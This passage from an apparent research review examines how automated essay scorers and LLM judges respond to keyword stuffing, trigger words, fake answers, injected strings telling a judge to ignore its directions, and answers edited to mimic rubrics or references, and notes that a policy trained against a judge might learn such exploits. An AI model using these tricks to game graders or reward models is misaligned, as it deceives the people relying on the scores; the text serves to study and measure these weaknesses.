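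In year 9, the models' totals differed from the average of two human graders by 2.7 to 4.2 points out of 27. In year 12, where the researchers tried only two of the models, the difference was 3.4 to 5.0 points. GPT-4.1 gave the highest scores, marking year 12 essays 4.7 points above the human average of about 14, and a prompt telling it not to be lenient reduced that gap by less than half a point. In the paper's own results, only 36% to 68% of the models' totals fell within the range of human scores, although the paper concludes that they always did. That range is also wide, because its bottom is the sum of the lower human scores on each criterion and its top is the sum of the higher ones. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

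Human graders are also an imperfect standard. In Estonia's upper secondary examination, two people grade every essay, and a third steps in if their scores differ by more than 30%. In 2024, 8.5% of 7,672 essays needed a third grader. Of the 96 students who appealed that year, 60% had their scores raised.

Karjus and colleagues propose keeping people in charge of the final mark. A model could replace one of the two human graders, with a human moderator settling large disagreements, or models could direct human graders toward borderline or unusual essays. The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, and the researchers interpret it as ruling out fully automated grading of high-stakes examinations without meaningful human control.

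They also tested writing to the rubric by turning its nine criteria into instructions, having GPT-4.1 write 20 essays from them, and having the same model grade the essays with the stricter prompt. Nineteen essays got full marks and the other lost one point. By comparison, the model gave the year 12 students an average of 18.2, and the two human graders together gave full marks only nine times across 764 student essays. No human graded the generated essays, so they may have been excellent, or they may have matched the rubric's wording better than its purpose. GPT-4.1 may also favor its own writing.

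## Experiments with keyword-stuffed essays and short answers

The BABEL experiments didn't separate the effect of keywords from the effects of length and rare words. Researchers can separate these effects by changing one feature of an answer and scoring it again. Most experiments of this kind have used trained scorers, which are programs fitted to answers graded by people, but a few recent ones have used LLM judges.

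### Construct-irrelevant response strategies

In educational measurement, the construct is the knowledge or skill that examiners want to measure. A construct-irrelevant response strategy is a way of raising a score without having more of that knowledge or skill. Keyword echo and padding are examples. The term appears in the title of a 2014 paper by Bejar, Flor and colleagues, *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*.

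An ETS patent by Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019), *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines*, describes the basic method, which is to score a set of answers, change each one as a candidate using a given strategy would, and score them again. Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, wanted test makers to assess how susceptible a scoring program is to such strategies before using it. They tried their approach on open-source short-answer scoring programs from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a public competition. According to Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don’t take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer*, those programs were vulnerable to answers that repeated themselves or added words from the question or general academic vocabulary.

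The method works only if the transformation does not improve the answer. Sometimes that is obvious, but often a person has to grade both versions to check.

### How a scorer learns to reward words

A trained scorer learns which features of an answer predict the marks people gave. Suppose 200 students answer the bread question. Of the 100 who mention fermentation, 80 get full marks, and of the other 100, only 20 do. A program that awards full marks for the word and nothing otherwise will be right about 160 of the 200 students. Training on these answers does little to make the program use other features, because students who use the word usually understand the process. The program wrongly gives full marks to someone who uses the word without understanding the process, but few of its training answers are like that.

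Scorers also have to tolerate misspellings, such as "bambboo" for "bamboo", an example given by Ding and colleagues. Many programs do this by looking at short runs of characters, such as "bam" and "amb", as well as whole words. This makes them fairer to poor spellers, but it also allows fragments of the right words to earn marks.

Ding and colleagues generated 25,000 wrong answers to ten ASAP questions in science and English, using 25 methods. Some answers were random characters. Others were closer to what a desperate student might try, including correct answers with the words shuffled and lists of nouns taken from the question's source material and from students' answers. One such list, for a question about how pandas resemble koalas and how both differ from pythons, began "panda eat bamboo koala eucalyptus python".

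They tested a conventional classifier, which used runs of characters, runs of words and the answer's length, and a neural network. The neural network agreed better with human graders on real answers, with a weighted kappa of 0.77 against 0.67 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But it correctly gave a zero to only 53% of the fake answers, compared with 77% for the conventional classifier. As with e-rater, good agreement on ordinary answers did not reliably predict how a program would score strange ones.

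Both programs were more likely to give credit when the fake answers came from students' own vocabulary than when they came from general English text, as one would expect if the programs had learned to associate particular words with marks. On one chemistry question, the simpler program even gave credit to more than 90% of the random-character answers. It awarded full marks to "nswvtnvakgxpm", apparently because the string contains "kg", an important unit in the correct answers, and letter pairs found in words such as "constant" and "investigation". The researchers tried removing single words and runs of characters from the program's inputs. For most types of fake answer, it then rejected every one, but the change would also penalize students who know the content and spell badly.

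Ding and colleagues assumed that all the fake answers deserved zero and had no human grade them. That assumption is safe for random characters but doubtful for shuffled correct answers, up to 60% of which got at least partial credit. Short-answer graders usually forgive bad grammar, and a teacher who asks what pandas eat might accept "bamboo Pandas eat like to". Shuffling does more damage to a comparison of pandas, koalas and pythons, because the reader can no longer tell which animal the student is describing. The 60% figure is therefore an upper limit on the false positive rate for shuffled answers.

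### Overstable and oversensitive scorers

A scorer is overstable if large changes to an answer barely affect the score, and oversensitive if small changes affect it a lot. Singla and colleagues found both faults in the same three neural essay scorers: SkipFlow, a memory network, and a scorer built on the language model BERT. They used 100 essays for each of the eight ASAP questions, all written by high school students and scored by human graders.

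Singla and colleagues used integrated gradients to divide each essay's score among its words, then deleted words, starting with those that contributed least. The BERT scorer kept at least 95% of its original agreement with human graders when a quarter of the words were deleted, and the other two scorers kept that much after even larger deletions. Deleting 40% of the words changed the memory network's scores by less than 1%, although deleting about as many without this ranking had lowered them by 20% in an earlier experiment. The shortened essays were often ungrammatical. Shuffling the sentences changed scores by an average of 10% for SkipFlow and 2% to 3% for the others, and almost half of the scores that changed rose. The researchers concluded that the scorers treated an essay as a bag of words, in which a few words determine the score and their order hardly matters.

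This also explains how a scorer can have both faults. If the score depends on a few words, an editor can wreck the rest of the essay without changing the score, or raise the score by adding more such words. Singla and colleagues used a computer search to find these words, known as triggers. Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" to essays on one question raised every SkipFlow score, by half the scale on average. The question was about the mood of a memoir in which the writer remembers a welcoming family home, so a good essay might well contain those words. This is perhaps the purest case of keyword echo among the attacks from this period.

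Most triggers worked less well. Singla and colleagues write that three to five words could fool the models more than 95% of the time, but in their detailed results, three-word triggers raised the scores of between 41% and 100% of essays, depending on the scorer and the question. Many trigger words appeared in few training essays, mostly at one score level. "Homesickness" appeared mostly in essays with top marks on one question, and the misspelling "conclution" appeared mostly in essays that scored zero. If a word appears only in excellent training essays, the scorer can't learn from them that bad essays may contain it too.

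A student can't run this kind of search during an exam, but someone else could run it beforehand and share the results. In *Fooling Automatic Short Answer Grading Systems*, Filighera, Steuer and Rensing (2020) tested whether triggers found on one set of questions would work on another. Their grader was a BERT model trained on SciEntsBank, a collection of school science questions with reference answers. It classified student answers as correct, incorrect or contradictory by comparing them with the reference answers. They searched for triggers using incorrect answers from a separate collection about electricity, then added the triggers to the start of incorrect SciEntsBank answers.

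On questions that were not in the training data, the grader marked 27.4% of incorrect answers as correct before any tampering. Putting "none would" in front of those answers raised the figure to 37.5%. When the researchers tried their triggers on a second copy of the grader, trained in the same way, "nowhere changes" raised the rate from about 27% to 50%. They concluded that a student could pass an examination with a 50% pass mark without answering anything correctly. But that student would have an expected score of about 50%, and so only a roughly even chance of passing. The student would also need to know a little about the topic, because many of the answers that gained credit showed some familiarity with it.

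The experiment shows that a grader given a reference answer can still respond to words unrelated to it. It isn't evidence of keyword echo, because these phrases don't come from the reference answers. No human graded the altered answers, but a teacher would be very unlikely to give extra marks for "nowhere changes".

### Keywords or length?

If scorers reward keywords, adding relevant text to an essay should help its score more than adding irrelevant text. In *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) altered 2,600 ASAP essays by up to 25% each and gave them to five scorers. They added Wikipedia sentences about the question's topic, or sentences from the passage the students had read, to some essays. They added unrelated Wikipedia sentences, song lyrics, extracts from political speeches or false statements to others.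 They also deleted text, shuffled sentences, introduced grammatical errors and swapped words for synonyms.

The scorers treated relevant and irrelevant additions much alike. Length had a clearer effect, as additions at the start raised the marks of more essays when they increased the total length than when the researchers kept it constant. Much of the apparent credit for keywords from these scorers may have been credit for extra text.

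But the five programs behaved very differently. EASE, which uses hand-designed features, raised the scores of about 80% of altered essays. LSTM-MoT, a neural scorer that averages over the essay's words, raised the scores of only about 9% of essays with added text and usually lowered the rest substantially. The memory network raised the scores of about half of these essays, by around 30% of the scale, and lowered most of the others. Kabra and colleagues conclude that unrelated content increases scores on average, but this does not describe LSTM-MoT well.

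Kabra and colleagues also generated BABEL essays from keywords in the questions. The memory network gave them the highest scores on four of the eight questions. On the other four, the highest scores came from a program that Liu, Xu and Zhu designed to resist manipulation in *Automated Essay Scoring based on Two-Stage Learning* (2019). Liu and colleagues trained it to give low scores to essays with shuffled text and to essays written for a different question, but it still gave BABEL's nonsense at least 87% of the score range on all eight questions. One likely reason is that its relevance check had learned to catch essays on the wrong topic, while BABEL's text keeps mentioning the right one. In Kabra and colleagues' results, SkipFlow and LSTM-MoT gave the BABEL essays less than 60% of the range on every question, although they write that almost all the models gave at least 60%.

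Perelman attributed BABEL's success with e-rater partly to its long, rare words. Singla and colleagues found the opposite in their neural scorers, where "legerdemain" and "propinquity" counted against an essay and more common words such as "celebration" counted in its favor. A trick that works on one trained scorer may fail on another because each has learned different associations.

### What people did with the same essays

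Kabra and colleagues asked 200 people to grade some of the altered essays, choosing types of alteration that the programs had handled badly. One group saw the original essay with its score and then graded the altered version, and the other group graded both versions.

| Change to the essay | People who lowered the score | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| Song lyrics added | 91.8% | 32.8% |
| True but unrelated statements added | 88.6% | 29.2% |
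| Related Wikipedia sentences added | 87.2% | 38.2% |
| False statements added | 79.9% | 23.9% |
| Sentences repeated | 71.6% | 15.6% |
| Sentences shuffled | 68.6% | 24.2% |

The row for related Wikipedia sentences matters most here because it is the closest to keyword stuffing, but its figures may be wrong. They are identical to those published for randomly deleting sentences, including the share of people who raised the score, which suggests a copying error.

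Singla and colleagues used only two human raters, but both had more than five years of experience in language testing. The raters saw 50 pairs from each test and agreed that the shuffled and shortened essays should lose marks. They thought essays with trigger words should lose only a few marks because those essays had barely changed.

In both studies, people compared two versions of an essay and so knew to look for a change, whereas the programs scored one essay at a time. A person who saw only the altered version might have lowered the mark by less, particularly when sentences were shuffled in an essay that was already disorganized. This matters less for the triggers, because the raters wanted a small reduction while some programs raised the score by half the scale. The 2001 e-rater challenge is a better model for this kind of comparison, because its readers graded each essay without knowing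 what the writer was attempting.

### Do LLM judges fall for keyword echo?

A general-purpose LLM judge can grade a question without training on marked answers to it, so it has no chance to learn that "kg" is associated with high marks on one chemistry question. It can also process sentences well enough to distinguish a list of nouns from a claim. These are good reasons to expect it to resist the older attacks, but there is little direct evidence.

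*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an open-weight model, on SciEntsBank. The model received the question, the reference answer and the student's answer. The "rubric" in the published prompts was only a list of grade labels, such as "correct" and "contradictory", so this was mainly reference-guided grading. The model agreed with the human labels on 76% of answers when choosing between two labels and 57% when choosing among five. With five labels, it tended to be lenient and often called irrelevant answers partially correct.

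Deng and colleagues then altered real student answers. Added hyphens, unusual characters and paraphrasing barely changed the grader's accuracy or improved it slightly. Typing errors, simulated scanning errors and unimportant extra words reduced it somewhat. Automatically replacing words with synonyms reduced it most, and they conclude that the grader is sensitive to synonyms.

The substitutes were not real synonyms, so that result is not worrying evidence of reference anchoring. In one of the two examples they discuss, the substitution program changed "The motor will go on" to "The alarm will go off". The reference answer was that the motor will run, so the judge was right to reject the new version. In the other, the substitution produced gibberish about "fine particles", though the judge also wrongly claimed that the student had named quartz. The paraphrases are a better test of wording,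 and they did little harm.

In a second experiment, Deng and colleagues replaced every student answer with the same string. They tried several strings, including some that told the judge to ignore its directions or imitated its scoring format. The simplest was the word "solution", which the judge marked correct 4.6% of the time and partially correct another 5%. On a question about the masses of two solutions, the judge wrote that the student had correctly explained why the masses were equal, evidently taking the explanation from the reference answer. This resembles keyword echo because "solution" is relevant to that question, but the researchers used the same word for every question and didn't test answers made from each reference's own key terms.

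Only one study in this group, *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), gave the same kinds of fake answers to a trained scorer and an LLM judge. It used 71 medical questions that describe a patient and ask, for example, for the most likely diagnosis. The researchers' trained scorer, ACTA, finds the most similar answer in a collection of human-graded ones and copies its grade. On real answers it is almost as accurate as a human grader. The researchers, most of them at the US National Board of Medical Examiners, tried words copied at random from the patient description and short summaries of the case written by ChatGPT, neither of which contains a diagnosis except by accident.

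ACTA accepted 6.1% of the copied words and 18.9% of the summaries, while GPT-4 accepted 11% and 3%. The researchers gave GPT-4 only 100 answers of each kind, so its higher rate on copied words could be due to chance, but the difference on summaries is too large to be. The researchers also describe earlier work in which Baldwin and colleagues (2025) had a medical expert choose keywords from the description, and tried four other ways of reusing it. The five strategies fooled a similarity-based scorer 6% to 16% of the time.

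GPT-4's explanations for its mistakes resemble the "solution" case. Given random words from the description, it sometimes worked out the diagnosis from the question and credited the student with it. It also accepted "man, 36, suffers sleepiness, ED, weight gain, hypertension" where the correct answer was a sleep study, on the grounds that the symptoms pointed to one. A judge's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but these mistakes look different from the "kg" error. ACTA and the ASAP scorers gave credit because an answer resembled answers that had earned it, while the LLM judges seem to have filled in what a sparse answer left out. If so, subject knowledge could make a judge more vulnerable to keyword echo in one respect, because it can infer what the student might have meant.

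Two other recent tests had different results. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) examined LLM judges that compare a free-text answer with a reference, and found them generally robust to low-effort manipulation of the text. But *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) tested models that judge whether a passage is relevant to a search query, and found that inserting the query, or just its words, into irrelevant passages and strings of random words led models to label them as relevant. Relevance is easier to fake than correctness because topical words are normally good evidence of it, but a sensible reader would not judge a string of random words relevant.

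### Missing comparisons

GPT-4's results on the medical questions came from a prompt with no reference answer. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues also tried prompts with examples of correct answers, with and without the question, but reported results only for the prompt without examples because it performed best overall. The other results would show whether the examples made GPT-4 more or less likely to accept copied words.

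Li and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of rubric terms. They had a language model make weak answers look better on each criterion while keeping their flaws. Those answers also gained facts and smoother prose, so they don't isolate the effect of the terms. Answer B in the bread example would isolate it, since it contains the rubric's words and almost nothing else.

Nobody appears to have compared how an LLM judge grades Ding and colleagues' noun lists with a rubric, with a reference answer, and with neither. It also seems that nobody has had people grade such lists without telling them that some of the answers were fake. Both experiments would be easy to run because the 25,000 answers are public. They would also update the evidence, because GPT-4 and Qwen 2.5-72B are old models and their error rates may overstate those of current ones.

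## The same answers graded with and without a rubric or reference

### Answers edited to resemble the aid

Li and colleagues compared judges with and without a rubric or reference on the same answers, including weak answers that a language model had edited to look better. Their test, ComplexEval, uses 1,056 pairs of answers to prompts in 12 areas, including coding, translation and open questions. The pairs come from an existing benchmark that records which answer is better but had no references or rubrics. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reference answers, and a language model also wrote the rubrics. The rubric for open questions gave 45% of the weight to factual accuracy, 20% each to completeness and clarity, and the rest to style and originality.

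GPT-4o-mini then edited the weaker answer in each pair in two ways. To make the answer resemble the reference, it could swap in two or three of the reference's terms, copy the reference's framing and borrow one linking phrase, but it could not change the facts or reasoning. To exploit the rubric, it could add one or two true but trivial facts, hedges such as "research suggests", filler, linking words and more academic synonyms, but it had to keep every error.

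Six judges scored each answer separately, with and without the aid. Li and colleagues compared the two scores in each pair and treated a gap of half a point or less as a tie. The percentages below show accuracy on the unedited answers, with the change due to the aid in brackets.

| Judge | No aid | With reference | With rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.14 | 69.81 (+2.67) | 66.89 (−0.25) |
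| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.24 | 73.98 (+4.74) | 69.78 (+0.54) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.52 | 70.64 (+3.12) | 70.80 (+3.28) |
| QwQ-32B | 68.62 | 72.62 (+4.00) | 70.30 (+1.68) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.32 | 72.89 (+0.57) | 72.72 (+0.40) |
| o4-mini | 73.58 | 76.33 (+2.75) | 74.15 (+0.57) |

On the edited answers, every judge did slightly worse with the aid than without it.

| Judge | Edited toward reference: no aid | Edited toward reference: with reference | Edited toward rubric: no aid | Edited toward rubric: with rubric |
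|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.94 | 60.47 (−0.47) | 65.01 | 64.42 (−0.59) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.72 | 58.06 (−1.66) | 67.20 | 66.32 (−0.88) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.72 | 56.53 (−0.19) | 63.64 | 63.53 (−0.11) |
| QwQ-32B | 62.10 | 60.95 (−1.15) | 68.67 | 66.51 (−2.16) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.31 | 59.81 (−4.50) | 71.47 | 69.26 (−2.21) |
| o4-mini | 64.90 | 63.90 (−1.00) | 71.25 | 71.11 (−0.14) |

### How much of the damage came from the aid

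With a reference, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 73.98% on the unedited answers to 58.06% on the edited ones, a drop of 15.92 points. Without a reference, it fell from 69.24% to 59.72%, or 9.52 points. The drop was therefore about three-fifths as large when the judge couldn't see the reference that the edits imitated. The other 6.40 points arise because the reference raised accuracy by 4.74 points on the unedited answers and lowered it by 1.66 points on the edited ones.

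The other judges mostly followed the same pattern. On average, judges without a reference did 8.3 points worse when answers were edited toward the reference. Having the reference helped by 3.0 points on unedited answers but hurt by 1.5 points on edited ones. DeepSeek-R1 was the exception, since the reference gave it almost no help on unedited answers and hurt by 4.50 points on edited ones.

Rubrics had smaller effects, both helpful and harmful. When the answers were edited, DeepSeek-V3 dropped by 2.04 points without the rubric and by 3.46 with it. The drops differ because the rubric raised its result by 0.54 points on unedited answers and lowered it by 0.88 on edited ones, or only about nine of 1,056 pairs. Averaged over the six judges, the rubric added 1.0 point on unedited answers and subtracted 1.0 on edited ones.

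Chen and colleagues write that rubrics help on standard answers and hurt on adversarial ones, and that this reversal "would not occur in holistic evaluation". This is trivially true because a holistic judge has no rubric to help or hurt it. Adversarial answers can also mislead holistic judges, though. In Li and colleagues' results, the edits reduced unaided judges' accuracy by more than adding the aids then reduced it.

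Whether a rubric or reference improves overall accuracy depends on how many answers resemble the edited ones. On these figures, a reference would raise DeepSeek-V3's overall accuracy unless more than 74% of pairs contained an answer edited toward it. The threshold is 38% for DeepSeek-V3 with a rubric and 11% for DeepSeek-R1 with a reference. Few exam candidates could imitate a reference they hadn't seen, but a policy trained against a judge for long enough might produce mostly answers of this kind.

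### Problems with the test

Nobody rejudged the pairs after the edits. Li and colleagues assume the weaker answer stayed weaker, although the edits toward the rubric added true facts and the edits toward the reference added wording from what was usually a better answer. If an edit improved an answer enough to win, a judge that switched to it was right but was marked wrong. This probably makes the drop in unaided accuracy look larger than it was. It could also distort the comparison between aided and unaided judges if the aid made real improvements easier to notice.

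Two of the judges also helped build the test. GPT-4o-mini wrote the edits, and without an aid it lost more accuracy to both kinds of edit than any other judge did. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the references and gained the most from them. Both results are consistent with models favoring their own writing, though with six judges either could be a coincidence.

The half-point threshold for a tie has a large effect on some results. Li and colleagues also scored the unedited answers with only identical scores as ties, counting each tie as either half a success or none. The reference helped every judge under all three rules, but DeepSeek-R1 gained 0.57 points with the threshold, 5.73 with ties worth half, and 3.17 with ties worth nothing. They give no such variants for the edited answers, and no confidence intervals, so losses of a point or two could easily depend on the rule. All 12 comparisons on edited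 answers went the same way, which is some reassurance, but the judges scored the same pairs, so the comparisons aren't independent.

The sample also exaggerates the typical effect because, after a trial with 40 pairs from each area, Li and colleagues drew most of their pairs from the areas where the edits had changed accuracy most. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may be harder to fool, or may have R1's problem more severely.

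### Edits aimed at one bias at a time

In a second test, with 400 single answers, DeepSeek-R1 wrote edits that each targeted one bias. It copied the reference's style to test for format bias, and its theorems and methods (in mathematics) or main events (in stories) to test for solution fixation. Other edits exploited gaps in the rubric. The rest improved an answer on one criterion to see whether the judge would also raise its scores on the others, a halo effect that Li and colleagues call criteria entanglement.

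For creative writing, an edit succeeded if it raised the score by at least half a point, and the table gives the percentage of stories where it did. The first column gives the rate for unedited stories, whose scores could presumably still rise because judges don't always give the same story the same score.

| Judge | Unedited | Format | Solution fixation | Rubric gaps | Entanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
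| GPT-4o-mini | 4 | 12 | 19 | 15 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15 | 19 | 45 | 27 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 20 | 44 | 15 | 22 |
| QwQ-32B | 19 | 28 | 52 | 29 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | 22 | 53 | 18 | 34 |

Copying the reference's events was by far the most effective edit, but it isn't obvious that the higher scores were wrong. In the example Li and colleagues give, an anonymous traveler who wanders into a design studio becomes a troubled woman with a blank journal, and the landlord advises her to change how her story ends. QwQ's score rose from 5.19 to 6.81. Li and colleagues think the additions cheapen the story's mystery, but plenty of readers would prefer a main character with a problem.

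The mathematics results are more convincing because the judge's task, finding the first faulty step in an Olympiad solution, has a right answer. An edit succeeded if the judge located the error before the edit but not after it. GPT-4o-mini stopped locating the error in 55% of cases when the faulty solution was edited to match the official solution's style, compared with 8% for unedited solutions. When the faulty solution was edited to use the official methods, the rate rose from 11% to 47% for QwQ and from 8% to 36% for R1. The references were correct, and the editing model had instructions to leave each error in its original step.

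In role-play, judges deduct points for specific faults. Edits that exploited gaps in the rubric left the three ordinary models' rates between 2% and 16%, close to those for unedited dialogue. Li and colleagues call the bias in role-play negligible and credit the method of deducting points. But the rates for the two reasoning models roughly doubled, from 15% to 30% for QwQ and from 13% to 25% for R1.

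These rates don't show how much the reference or rubric contributed, because Li and colleagues publish no results for judges that graded the 400 answers without one. The first test gives good reason to think that such judges would also have been fooled. For the entanglement edits, part of any rise in the role-play scores was also deserved, because the instructions told the editing model to remove repetition and fix contradictions.

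### Reasoning models

Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, are more vulnerable to misleading aids. In the first test, the two aids lowered R1's accuracy on edited answers by an average of 3.4 points and V3's by only 1.3. QwQ lost 1.7 points and its ordinary counterpart, Qwen2.5-32B, lost 0.5. But o4-mini, also a reasoning model, lost only 0.6 points. Each reasoning model remained more accurate than the ordinary model from the same developer, even on edited answers and with the aid, so these results don't support using the ordinary models instead.

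Their explanation is that longer reasoning gives a model more opportunities to compare the answer with the reference point by point. Their example is a judge's reasoning about a scene between Katniss and President Snow from *The Hunger Games*, which repeatedly cites what the characters did "in the original". But under the rubric for that criterion, the judge had to penalize behavior that contrasted with the original dialogue, so the narrowness came from the rubric.

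### Examination answers graded with and without the key

Most answers are not written to deceive a judge. For those, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) provides the best comparison. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations then served as judges. For 12 of the questions, they graded the same answers with the full rubric, with the official answer but no criteria, and with neither.

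Lin measured reliability with an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between answers rather than between judges. The correlation was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer, so removing the criteria made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well reduced the correlation to 0.628 and inflated scores by 0.074 of full marks.

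Without the key, the spread of scores between answers shrank to about a third of its original width on questions that the judges could check only against the key. The spread didn't narrow on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could work out for themselves. Reasoning effort made almost no difference to the scores when the judges had the rubric, but it mattered when they had to solve the question before grading it.

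The most likely explanation for the higher scores is that holistic judges gave credit for wrong answers. But no human marked the answers, so some of the extra credit may have gone to correct answers that the key had excluded. Judges without the key also took marks off correct answers. Lin had included the official answers among those to be graded, and these judges gave them an average of 95.7% of full marks.

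High reliability does not rule out reference anchoring either. Six judges that all reject the same correct answer because it differs from the key agree perfectly. The intraclass correlation would rise whether the key made all the judges accurate or made them all reject the same correct answers.

The experiment is also small. Each judge graded each answer once per condition. Three of the 12 questions have no official answer, so the second and third conditions were the same for those questions. All three are writing tasks, and the judges gave all six writers nearly the same marks on them in every condition. Without human graders, it is unclear whether the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart.

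### When a reference helps

The contrast with ComplexEval, where a reference added only about three points, probably has to do with how many good answers a question allows. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge of article summaries scored 0.552 when given a human-written summary in place of the article, no better than the 0.565 it scored with neither. A good summary can include a fact that another good summary leaves out, so a judge often can't tell from the reference whether a claim is true. On questions with one correct answer, the judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong answers) was 0.645 with nothing to consult and 0.919 with the reference.

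As the researchers point out, part of that gain is mechanical because the correct answers in the second test repeat the reference. A judge that only matched strings would do well. The test contains no correct answers that look different from the reference, which are the ones reference anchoring would penalize.

Official solutions also helped all five models in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026). GPT-5.2's average error on school physics questions, for example, fell from 13.1% of the marks to 8.3%. For open-ended prompts, how the judge uses the reference seems to matter. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found only modest gains from earlier judging prompts that supplied a reference with little guidance, and clearer gains from one that told the judge how to use it.

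### Human-written and model-written rubrics

Lin's criteria added little to the official answer, and the rubrics in ComplexEval changed accuracy by about a point. Other experiments have found much larger effects, both good and bad, depending on who wrote the rubric and what the writer knew.

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers with human preferences and had people write a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers. Most rubrics have four to six yes-or-no items. Seven judges then chose the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the human-written rubric. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

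| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

The human rubrics outperformed the models' own by 22 to 28 points. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two human criteria picked at random from the full rubric, far above its result with a complete rubric of its own. Having the models generate more rubrics or revise them repeatedly didn't close the gap.

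One task was to write Java code that converts database queries from SQL to MongoDB in "all the cases", which is impossible. The human rubric required the answer to admit this and define what it would cover. The judge model wrote its own rubric, which called for particular software libraries and complete coverage. Under that faulty rubric, an answer that falsely claimed to handle every case beat one that explained the problem and solved part of it, which is an example of form-only satisfaction. Zhang and colleagues found that five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. More than half of the model-written criteria matched nothing in the human rubric, though some may still have been sensible.

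The size of the benefit over holistic judging doesn't carry over to ordinary answers. Zhang and colleagues kept pairs that were likely to mislead a holistic judge, for example because the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident, which is why two judges scored well below the 50% expected from guessing. The human rubrics also had an advantage because the correct verdicts were human preferences, and people who agree on what a prompt requires will tend to write similar rubrics and prefer the same answers. The comparison between the two kinds of rubric is fairer, because the judges applied both to the same pairs.

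A good rubric didn't eliminate errors either. In one case, the human rubric required complete replacement code. The judge noted that one answer didn't provide it, but chose that answer anyway for its better explanation.

In RubricBench, a judge's own rubric was at least better than none. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*. They used two datasets. JudgeBench has difficult pairs of answers in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and PPE is a large collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B each wrote rubrics in several ways and judged with them. Accuracy is again in percent.

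| Judge and benchmark | No rubric | Written from the prompt alone | Written after seeing sample answers | Refined repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 55.6 | 42.9 | 66.8 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o, PPE | 67.1 | 55.2 | 64.7 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.1-405B, JudgeBench | 57.4 | 41.5 | 56.0 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3.1-405B, PPE | 66.9 | 56.7 | 65.9 | 70.9 |

Judges did 10 to 16 points worse with rubrics written from the prompt alone than with no rubric. Rubrics written after seeing sample answers removed most of that loss, but in three of the four rows the judges still did slightly worse than with no rubric. Only the refined rubrics helped in all four rows. To refine them, Shen and colleagues split any criterion that more than two of eight sample answers met, and removed criteria that duplicated others or that favored a weak model's answers over a strong model's.

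Some of the naive rubrics may have steered GPT-4o toward wrong answers, but ties could also help explain the 42.9% accuracy. A judge in this setup prefers an answer only if its total is strictly higher, and vague criteria that both answers meet will produce many ties. If ties counted as errors, accuracy could fall below 50% even if no criterion favored the wrong answer. The judge without a rubric compared the answers directly, so it didn't have this problem.

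The two papers probably disagree about self-written rubrics because they tested different kinds of answer pairs. When the worse answer's only advantages are length and formatting, almost any list of requirements will direct the judge to something more relevant. On a hard mathematics problem, a rubric that a model writes without solving the problem can ask for clear steps and a justified conclusion, but it can't include the answer. Lin's judges had the same difficulty when they graded without the answer key.

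Even experts may do poorly with rubrics in legal work. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practicing attorneys assess a language model's answers to 30 legal tasks, written at three intended levels of quality. When the attorneys compared answers in pairs, their rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order. When they scored answers against rubrics, the correlation was 0.150. LLM judges showed the same pattern. Yang, Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that rubric criteria can be disconnected from quality as experts perceive it. But the gap could also come from the comparison format, because attorneys comparing pairs saw two answers side by side, while rubric scores have to be consistent from one answer to the next. Separating the two explanations would require attorneys to score single answers without a rubric, or to compare pairs with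 one.

### Criteria graded together

An LLM judge that grades a whole rubric in one pass may change its verdict on one criterion, such as whether an answer says that gluten traps the gas in bread dough, when the other criteria change, even though they don't affect whether the answer says this. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference and measures it by having the same model grade criteria one at a time and then all together.

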